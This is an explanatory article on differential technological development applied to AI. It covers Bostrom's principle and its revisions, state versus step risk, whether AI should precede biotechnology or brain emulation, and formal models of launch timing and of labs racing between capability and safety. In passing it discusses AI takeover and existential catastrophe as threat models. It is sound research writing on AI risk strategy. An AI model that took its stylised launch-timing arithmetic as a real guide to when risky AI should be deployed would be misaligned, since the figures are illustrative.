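# Differential technological development applied to AI

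## What the principle says and where it came from

Differential technological development is the principle that people should speed up technologies that lower risk relative to technologies that raise it, because the order in which they arrive can matter more than the overall speed. Suppose the world will eventually have both gene-synthesis machines that let a small laboratory build a deadly, contagious virus and a vaccine against that virus. If clinics have the vaccine before anyone can buy the machine, doctors can contain an outbreak caused by a leak or an attack. If the machine comes ten years before the vaccine, one careless technician could start a pandemic in that time with nothing to stop it.

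Anders Sandberg gives a historical example in *Differential Technology Development*. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks that if they had come first, they would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. Somebody would still have had to ship the vaccine across the Atlantic and give it to the people there.

Much of the recent interest in the principle concerns artificial intelligence, where several terms are common. A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not it is permitted or inclined to do it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at virtually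 all intellectual work. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The worry about AI concerns the order of development. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method of ensuring its safety.

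### How the wording changed

The practice predates the term. Sandberg suggests that the earliest case may be the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

The name comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who argued that nobody can make a ban watertight when a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could destroy humanity if the banned technology is destructive nanobots, microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence, so he proposed trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies"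 and accelerate that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He considered work that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" does it.

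Bostrom's list of things to accelerate included superintelligence, which looks odd now. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other threats, above all nanotechnology. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders whether opinion follows whichever danger people are discussing most, which was nanotechnology around 2002 and is AI now. People can accept Bostrom's definition in full and still disagree about what to speed up.

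Many later writers found the idea in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Sandberg cites as the origin. By then Bostrom had turned a policy suggestion into a named principle with new wording: "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. The new wording replaced "implementation" with "development", which shifts attention from how a technology is used to the research behind it. It also added existential risk to the definition itself and included risks from nature, so a system for deflecting asteroids now qualifies even though no other technology creates the danger.

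In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) kept that wording but extended it to technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it. He also explained the idea in relative terms, as slowing progress on risky technologies compared with progress on protective ones. The relative version is easier to satisfy, since a funder can follow it by speeding up protection and leaving everything else alone. He addressed his advice to anyone involved in invention, from researchers to legislators. He told them not to work on laser isotope separation, a technique that could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, but asked only that they think twice before accelerating machines that synthesise DNA. He said the principle offers no solution on its own if protective technologies stay much harder to build than destructive ones for a long time, or if destructive ones keep the advantage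 even once all the technology is mature.

The next version came from Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), who wanted governments to use the idea. *Differential technology development* calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Its model case is clean energy. Solar panels replace coal plants rather than making them safer or defending against their emissions, so the paper adds substitutes to safety and defensive technologies as things worth advancing. More fundamentally, it treats risk as depending on how technologies affect one another, whereas Bostrom's wording sorts them into dangerous and beneficial ones. A funder therefore has to look at a whole portfolio. Announcing the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink and colleagues said they had considered other names, including "differential progress", and saw merit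 in extending the idea beyond technology. The broadest such extension is differential intellectual progress, which covers risk-reducing understanding of any kind, including philosophy and strategy.

Sandbrink and colleagues later made their claim more modest. Their 2022 version presented "a responsible innovation principle". The December 2023 revision describes one consideration among others for innovation governance, which helps generate options that policymakers then assess on wider grounds. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, dropped the old name. Bostrom's principle is an instruction, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to delay a dangerous technology. The revised version gives them a reason only to include delay among the options, and other considerations may well outweigh it. In debates about AI safety, people usually mean something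 close to Bostrom's instruction.

### Why order matters even if everything arrives

A fatalist will object that someone will eventually build a dangerous technology anyway, so there is little point in trying to change the order in which technologies are developed. Bostrom (2009) stated this premise precisely in *The Future of Humanity* and called it the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

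The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight or cheap uranium enrichment, not the particular machines that provide them. If funders neglect one route to a capability, researchers may reach it by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route easy enough to need very little effort. Bostrom did not regard the conjecture as true by definition. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to obtain however long people tried, or people might do research forever and never build one particular thing. Obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

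Bostrom argued in 2019 that the principle holds even if the conjecture is true, because people could still influence when capabilities arrive, though not which ones eventually do. Protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones they guard against. Where that is impossible, people should keep the gap short, so that other countermeasures or luck can prevent disaster until the protection arrives. He added that timing also matters because an invention's effects depend on the society it arrives in. If civilisation is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, the worst ones should come late.

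An example with invented numbers shows how much the gap can matter. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10, the defence against it arrives in year 20, and each unprotected year carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Over the ten-year gap, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If funders bring the defence forward to year 15, the chance falls to about 4.9%. If regulators delay the dangerous technology until year 20, this source of risk disappears, assuming the defence works. Both technologies still arrive in all three cases, as the conjecture predicts.

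### Bans, slowdowns, acceleration and responsible innovation

A ban is meant to prevent a technology permanently, while differential development is meant only to delay it. If the completion conjecture is true, even a good ban only delays the technology, and its value depends on what people build in the meantime. Bans can still be useful, and Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of them in 2002. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He would keep bans as one of the tools for carrying out the principle, which seems right, since anyone who wants to hold a technology back needs some way of doing it. By 2019 Bostrom accepted that it can make sense to give up especially dangerous lines of research. He still rejected a general halt to invention, which he considered unrealistic, and he thought the permanent stagnation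 it would cause would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Slowing all progress is a different policy, and it can backfire. In the example above, halving the pace of all technology would delay the danger to year 20 and the defence to year 40. The gap would double to twenty years, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 18%. The case for a general slowdown therefore has to rest on things that continue at their own pace, such as lawmaking and the study of risks. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes the best version of that case. It is mainly a model of learning, in which waiting is valuable because time reveals how risky a technology is. The model can also include a second benefit, which is that a harmful technology may become safe at some rate as people find ways to mitigate it. That rate is lower, or at least no higher, when the technology is already in large-scale use. According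 to the paper, the view that society should "buy time" in this way is quite widespread among frontier AI laboratories. Limiting the speed of one risky technology while protective work continues at full speed changes the order of arrival, so it is a form of differential development, unlike a slowdown that also affects the protective work.

The same example partly supports speeding up everything. Doubling the pace of all technology shrinks the gap to five years and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.9%. This improvement depends on the defence speeding up exactly as much as the danger does, and on nothing else needing time to adapt. Someone following the principle would choose what to accelerate so that the defence keeps up. Nielsen points out that both those who follow the principle and those who would speed up everything assume the solution to technology's problems is more technology, and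 that both therefore shift power within society towards technologists.

The last related idea is responsible innovation, which is central to European Union discussions of science policy. Von Schomberg and Blok (2020), in *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis*, describe its guiding idea as steering science and technology towards outcomes that society wants. Sandbrink and colleagues noted in 2022 that such efforts had mostly shaped individual technologies. Reviewers applying responsible innovation to the gene-synthesis machine would look for ways to make it safer, perhaps by screening customers' orders. A funder thinking about relative timing would also consider the vaccine and could decide to fund it first.

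### The argument in four premises

For AI, the conclusion is that people who fund, carry out or regulate research should advance protective work relative to work that makes AI more dangerous. The argument requires all four of its premises.

1. Order changes total risk. The chance of catastrophe, added up over the whole course of events, is lower if protection comes before the danger or soon after it.

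2. People can tell beforehand which technologies lower risk. Bostrom pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He conceded that the principle makes little sense if the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise. There have to be clues, and people have to be able to read them while there is still time to act.

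3. Deliberate effort can change the order. Funders, companies and governments must be able to bring some technologies forward, or hold others back, by enough to matter. Sandbrink and colleagues treat this power to intervene, together with foresight, as a condition for any practical use of the idea.

4. In AI, the protective capabilities can be separated from the dangerous ones and be in use in time. Bostrom imagined elastic bands between some of the balls in the urn, so that pulling out one drags others along with it. A model that can find flaws in software may serve the engineer who wants to repair them or the thief who wants to exploit them, and the premise requires that developers can give the first a real advantage over the second. It also requires deployment. A repair that the engineer has written but not installed protects nobody.

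## Whether AI should come before or after biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain emulation

The first premise, that the order in which technologies arrive changes total risk, is easy to accept for a virus and its vaccine, because one is purely a danger and the other purely a defence. Superintelligence, however, might destroy humanity or protect it from every other threat, including engineered viruses. People who agree that order matters have therefore disagreed for more than twenty years about whether AI should come early or late.

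### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. A state risk grows the longer the world stays in a certain condition. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The risk of nuclear war grows in the same way while rival countries keep nuclear weapons. The earlier example of a 1% chance of catastrophe in each unprotected year was also a state risk. A step risk comes once, during a transition such as the arrival of superintelligence. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

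State risk is a reason to reach a safer condition quickly. Step risk is not in itself a reason to hurry or wait, but waiting helps if people use the time to prepare.

Bostrom thought superintelligence might be a step risk if AI went quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts this kind of decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which harm builds up over time. If harm does accumulate, each year of advanced AI use adds some risk, so treating AI as a single step makes developing it early look safer than it is.

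### The argument for AI first

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom built on his earlier case for early superintelligence by comparing what would happen if it came before or after advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that manufacture things with molecular precision. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its use by armies and terrorists without a superintelligence's help, and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. If superintelligence came first and turned out well, humanity might avoid the nanotechnology risk altogether. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

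By 2014 he had extended the argument to synthetic biology and other dangerous technologies. It depends on the premise that superintelligence would reduce the risks from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risks from superintelligence.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that building superintelligence carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that dangerous biotechnology carries a 10% chance, which falls to 1% if a successful superintelligence already exists to help. The chance of surviving both is higher if superintelligence comes first (0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2%) than if biotechnology does (0.90 × 0.80, or 72%), even though superintelligence is twice as dangerous in this example.

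That comparison holds the AI risk at 20% however long people wait. Let x be the AI risk once the world has come through the biotechnology transition. The two orders tie when 0.90 × (1 − x) = 0.792, which gives x = 12%. Anyone who thinks the extra time would bring the AI risk below 12% should prefer biotechnology first. The break-even point moves a good deal with the assumptions about biotechnology:

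| Biotechnology risk without superintelligence | Biotechnology risk with it | Survival, AI first | Survival, biotechnology first (AI risk still 20%) | AI risk at which the orders tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 20.0% |
| 3.3% | 0.3% | 79.8% | 77.3% | 17.5% |

So the answer depends partly on how much protection a successful superintelligence would give. Bostrom expected it to end wars and technology races mainly in scenarios where it forms a singleton, a single decision-making authority for the whole world. If several rival governments each had a superintelligence, one of them might use it to design pathogens, and the second or third row of the table would be more accurate.

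The answer also depends on how dangerous biotechnology is without AI's help. The 3.3% in the last row is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, 1 in 30, of the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century. With a risk that low, waiting has to cut the AI risk by only 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Better biosecurity would also lower that threshold, because superintelligence would have less to protect against.

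### What waiting would buy

Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that his case for speed assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever people build it, and he saw strong reasons to expect the risk to decline over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and they had found most of their best ideas within the previous ten years or so. International cooperation might also improve, and people might get better at reasoning about remote dangers. He also thought the state risks of the time were low, and that a catastrophe would be very unlikely if technology stood still for a decade.

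Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He compared this reduction with the state risks, using Ord's estimates. Over a century, these are about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics. Together they add about 0.003 percentage points a year, so on these figures a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

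The comparison is closer for other step risks. McAleese combined Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other future technologies into a total of about 8% this century, against 10% for AI. He concluded that accelerating AI might make sense if these other risks turned out to be higher than the AI risk, or were rising. But 8% spread evenly over a century is only 0.08 points a year, still far less than the one point he credits to alignment research. Hurrying would make sense only if the other dangers were bunched in the near future, or if alignment research was achieving much less than he guessed. (Ord's 10% for AI already assumes that people make a serious effort at safety, which is why it is so far below McAleese's 50%.)

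The estimate that AI risk falls by one percentage point a year is the weakest number here, and McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain. Returns to research might diminish, the number of researchers might grow, and experiments might become more relevant as the first superintelligence gets closer. He guessed that together these effects would make the risk fall in a roughly straight line. At his rate, the 20% risk in the worked example would take eight years to reach the break-even 12%. Developing AI first would therefore still be better if dangerous biotechnology were five years away, but not if it were fifteen years away.

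Waiting has risks that the example leaves out. If chips keep getting cheaper while leading developers hold back, more organisations will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some that cannot afford a safety team. A war could also end the cooperation that a delay depends on. McAleese still rejected rushing to build AI before other technologies, because that leaves less time for alignment. He preferred to slow all the risky technologies together while safety research continues, though he conceded that this may be hard to coordinate.

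In *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei challenges the claim that present risks are low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a star forming and a civilisation spreading from it must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a takeover by an AI that goes on to colonise space, because such an AI would be as visible as a spreading civilisation. It is more likely to be some other danger, especially one that comes before AI. Participants in the group replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then not colonise space. They also replied that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the hard step is in the past. These replies seem strong enough that the argument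 should shift the estimates only a little.

### Emulating a brain first

Bostrom's asymmetry may have exceptions, because some technologies might make AI safer if they came first. The most ambitious candidate is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on someone's diary only imitates the outputs. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the chatbot would probably invent one, while an emulation would either recall it or report that it couldn't.

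Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares brain emulation with AI written from scratch and with neuromorphic AI, which borrows some features of the brain without copying any particular one. He thinks expected safety follows a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a brain. It falls at first, because brain-like designs are messy and hard to align, then rises steeply for a near-exact copy, which would have compassion and other human values. He adds that psychologists already know something about screening people for antisocial tendencies, that brains tolerate small faults, and that one more human-level mind is unlikely to take over a world with billions of them.

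Bostrom was less reassured, because people can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows how a decent person would behave after being copied, sped up and offered a chance at world domination. He also pointed out that we would still have to face AI after emulation, since AI built without the brain's constraints would eventually be more powerful. If the switch to emulations carried a 5% risk and AI would otherwise carry a 20% risk, developing emulation first would reduce the total risk only if it lowered the AI risk to below about 15.8%.

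Eth thinks that developing brain emulation first could make AI safer, because the emulations would do the safety research. Bostrom calculated that careful emulations running 100,000 times faster than humans could do 50,000 years of thinking in a six-month lead over their competitors. Eth adds that people would probably choose unusually ethical candidates to copy. He concedes that these advantages might not last in the economy the economist Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, where employers copy the most profitable minds and fierce competition tempts firms to skimp on safety.

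A more practical objection is that developing one technology tends to bring about another, either as a stepping stone to the first or as an obvious application of it. Bostrom calls this technology coupling. Research towards brain emulation produces partial knowledge of how brains work, and someone may use it to build neuromorphic AI long before anyone can copy a whole brain. Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to be worse than AI written from scratch, because its builders would be copying parts of the brain they didn't understand, without copying human motives.

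To see how much coupling matters, suppose the chance of survival is 80% with AI from scratch and 70% with neuromorphic AI. Suppose also that emulation carries a 5% risk of its own but then cuts the risk from AI to 10%, which makes the overall chance of survival 85.5%. Pushing for emulation is then better than letting AI from scratch arrive first only if the push has less than about a 35% chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead.

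Eth proposes speeding up the tool that emulation needs most, which is probes small enough to record inside living brain tissue. He argues that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses. Electron microscopy shows structure but requires dead tissue, and MRI is too coarse. The probes would supply the missing detail, which neuromorphic AI could probably do without. Eth therefore wants this branch of nanotechnology to come before advanced AI, the reverse of Bostrom's order.

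Later developments support Eth on what is missing, but human emulation is still not close. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals, notably a worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording activity is harder still, and nobody has simultaneously captured every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to keep outpacing recording, so they want researchers to learn how structure determines function in small animals and then apply those rules to larger brains. If that works, emulation may not need Eth's probes.

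In March 2026 Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fruit-fly neurons controlling a simulated body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The fly walks, turns and grooms itself, but it cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. A human emulation with the same defect could not do research, which would remove the main reason for wanting emulations before AI.

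Stanford scientists have announced a more ambitious project, a digital twin of the human brain trained on data they plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Even if it succeeds, a model trained to match brain data may not reproduce the brain's causal processes. The result could be closer to brain-inspired AI than to an emulation, which is the outcome Bostrom feared.

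### Enhancing human intelligence first

Cleverer people might handle the arrival of AI better, but they would also build it sooner. Bostrom thought the earlier arrival need not be a loss. If AI arrives earlier only because all intellectual work has sped up, researchers will have made just as much progress on safety by the time it comes. He expected greater intelligence to speed up safety research more than AI development, because controlling a superintelligence seemed to depend on foresight and theory, while AI developers could rely more on trial and error. He also thought more capable people would be more likely to see why safety matters. He was less hopeful about problems that people solve through long experience, such as avoiding war, because faster technical progress would leave less time to learn.

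How far enhancement favours safety depends on how much alignment research needs rare brilliance. McAleese recommends turning safety problems into concrete benchmarks, so that researchers can make progress by trial and error. The better that works, the less brilliance alignment needs, and the weaker Bostrom's reason for expecting enhancement to help safety most.

Enhancement has a coupling problem too. Bostrom noted that a push for it could speed up genetic engineering more generally, and some of that knowledge might be useful for making weapons. Timing is a bigger problem. McAleese doubts that the first generation of genetically enhanced researchers would be ready before superintelligence if AI progress is fast. A child born in 2027 will not turn 25 until 2052. Eth suggests that neural probes might enhance people directly, which could help adults who are already working, but the probes he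 had in mind did not exist when he wrote.

### What is left now that AI is ahead

Bostrom's argument is a reason to speed up AI only if another dangerous technology might otherwise arrive before superintelligence. He said that, apart from the benefits to people now alive, the date superintelligence arrives may not matter much as long as the technologies come in the right order. Nanotechnology of the kind he feared is still hypothetical, and brain emulation has so far reached only the fruit fly. AI is ahead of both without further help, so neither gives developers a reason to speed it up. If anything, the lead leaves room to slow down and work on safety, and on McAleese's figures the state risk from doing so is tiny.

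AI's lead also makes emulation hard to recommend as a safer route. In 2014 Bostrom put emulation at least fifteen or twenty years away and said that speeding it up would matter mainly if AI came late. AI is now helping to advance emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues credit AI-driven reconstruction and faster microscopes with cutting the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, mapping the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would cost about $8.6 trillion.

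Biotechnology is the harder case, because AI is already changing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that if capable AI virologists spread widely, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. AI could give that sort of help long before it was powerful enough to protect everyone, so biological attacks may become easier for a period before superintelligence arrives. In the original example, developing AI first loses its whole advantage if that period adds a 9% chance of catastrophe. Slowing AI would also postpone this part of the biological danger. The original comparison left out this benefit because it treated the two technologies as independent.

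The question of order also arises within AI development. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, argues that the order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive, and that AI will not by default neutralise the risks it creates. AI that speeds up vaccine design and AI that helps an amateur make a pathogen could both come before superintelligence, and developers may have some influence over which of the two comes first.

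## Formal models of the race between safety and capability

The worked examples in the previous section fixed the risk from each technology in advance. Economists and philosophers have also built models in which the risk depends on what people do: when they launch a superintelligence, how hard they race, how fast the economy grows, or how an AI company divides its computers between making models stronger and making them safer. These models differ in why protection improves, and much of the disagreement about whether to hurry AI comes from this difference. In some models protection improves over time, in others society buys more protection as it gets richer, and in others protection comes largely from dedicated research.

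### When to launch

The simplest model has one decision-maker, who can launch a superintelligence *t* years from now. While the world waits, some other disaster may strike, at a constant rate *m* a year (a state risk). At launch, the superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability *p* (a step risk). That probability starts at p₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research goes on, so p = p₀e^(−rt). The chance of surviving both dangers is

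e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives rp = m(1 − p). At that point, the safety gained by waiting slightly longer just equals the expected loss to other disasters. The decision-maker should therefore launch when the remaining risk has fallen to m/(m + r), which takes (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r)/m] years. If the risk is already that low, they should launch at once. With m = 1% a year and p₀ = 20%, the rule gives these results:

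| Rate at which safety research cuts the risk (r) | Wait | Remaining risk at launch | Chance of surviving both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | none | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 5% | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 10% | 7.9 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 7.2 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 5.3 years | 2.4% | 92.6% |

Doubling the rate of safety progress from 10% to 20% a year nearly halves the risk at launch and shortens the wait, so it benefits both people who want AI soon and people who want it safe. At lower rates, faster progress does not shorten the wait. Below 4% a year, waiting isn't worth the exposure to other disasters, and between 4% and just under 12%, faster progress makes it worth waiting longer.

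The rule is very sensitive to *m*, and what belongs in *m* is partly a moral question. Suppose only existential catastrophes count. McAleese's figure for nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters was about 0.003% a year. With a 20% starting risk and r = 10%, the best wait is then about 65 years. Adding his 8% a century for engineered pandemics and other future technologies cuts it to about 32 years. (Safety research is unlikely to keep cutting the risk by 10% a year for that long, so these figures are no guide to an actual date.)

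Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) favors a much earlier launch because it takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so for them the main risk of waiting is ordinary death. Bostrom puts this risk at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average remaining life of 40 years. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that AI kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

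This threshold is so high mainly because of the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, a case Bostrom also considers, the threshold would be 33%. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting, which his later models include. With the same 20% starting risk and r = 10%, his version of the timing rule gives a wait of about three and a half months. He finds long waits worthwhile only when the starting risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace.

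Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest after developers have a system capable of general human-level work but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving development to less careful countries. He also notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves any one of them little time to pause alone.

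The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom defers their interests to later work and cites his own 2003 argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. The best timing also differs among people alive today. The old and the ill gain most from moving quickly, while a healthy 20-year-old loses less by waiting. Someone who thinks that life beyond about 70 adds little would also wait much longer. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

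Bostrom's paper is partly an answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard catastrophe as almost certain and argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI. If they are right about the risk, and safety research makes almost no progress, Bostrom's model also favours never launching. Much of the dispute is therefore about the initial risk (p₀) and the rate of safety progress (r) rather than ethics.

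These calculations assume that the decision-maker knows the risk. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than launch on a fixed date. *Technology Speed Limits* deals with a harder case, in which a company controls the technology and may know more about it than the regulator. The company may also gain more than society from success, or lose less from failure. People learn about the risks partly by waiting and partly by expanding their use of the technology, and they cannot undo that expansion.

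The paper's solution is a speed limit. The regulator caps expansion of the technology at the speed it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. This gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company has learned. A company that is keener than society to expand will go slower than the cap only when it sees a good reason for caution, so society benefits from letting it slow down. The proof assumes that the company and society agree on which outcomes are good and bad, so it does not cover a company that profits from a technology that harms everyone else.

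### When several developers race

No single decision-maker sets the launch date for AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the resulting race in 2016 and showed how the value of finishing first can weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. Later models explicitly include this trade-off as a safety tax, the extra resources needed to deploy an aligned AI system instead of an equally capable unaligned one.

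Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have developers buy compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) and split it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ,

where performance grows as (performance compute)^β. The number θ measures the safety tax, because it determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and compute becomes cheap enough for everyone to use four times as much in the same proportions. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by about 29%. Jensen and colleagues accordingly find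 that, among identical developers, dearer compute increases safety only when θ is greater than α/β.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the outcome almost certainly safe, because nobody else can compete and the winner can be careful without falling behind. A smaller subsidy to a slightly more cautious developer often lowers safety, since its rival may cut corners to keep up. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, so these results are observed patterns that have not been proved to hold in general. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers want to win the prize and see no further benefit in having advanced AI sooner.

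Two other models from 2022, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, concern what rivals know and share. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Stafford and Trager find that a leader with a comfortable lead has a reason to share some technology with a laggard who agrees to leave the race, but that this bargain fails when the two are nearly level.

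Safety techniques can encourage labs to take more risks, just as better brakes encourage some drivers to go faster, and this can cancel the benefit. In a simplified example, suppose a lab's chance of causing a disaster is proportional to its speed, and a new technique halves the danger at every speed. The lab will accelerate until the gain from going slightly faster matches the extra danger, which is now half as large. If doubling its speed would cut that marginal gain by more than half, the lab will stop short of doubling its speed and the total risk will fall. But the lab will more than double its speed, and the total risk will rise, if doubling would cut the marginal gain by less than half. The danger of this is greatest where being slightly faster always brings a large reward and nothing physical limits the pace.

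Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this effect in a model of three labs. The model covers a takeoff period from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe ruins all three. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

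In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't speed up. But they respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The model fixes each lab's safety spending at 5% of its compute, so it leaves out the possibility that labs would spend less on safety as methods improve.

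*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on safety research alone. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose their speed at every moment, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI exceeds a safety threshold that rises over time. Equally capable firms can both pause while they are only slightly above the threshold, but they race once they are far above it. Even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop, racing remains one possible equilibrium, because neither firm gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

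There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to copy what their rival had done in the previous round, while their own level of risk had no statistically clear effect in the same regressions. This fits the models' assumption that restraint depends on what rivals do, but it is only a weak guide to how laboratories would act, because company boards have more at stake and more time to think.

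### Whether growth buys safety

Growth models describe how a whole society divides its research between making people richer and keeping them alive, but leave out the race. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2016 why a rich society might turn towards safety. Each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to someone who already has plenty, while an extra year of life keeps its value.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in 2020. In his model, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but faster growth can improve the chance of long-run survival because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If society faces a 1% annual risk for the 50 years it needs to reach that point, its chance of survival is about 61%. If faster growth cuts the period to 25 years but raises the annual risk to 1.5%, the chance rises to about 69%. If the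 annual risk more than doubles, faster growth lowers the chance of survival.

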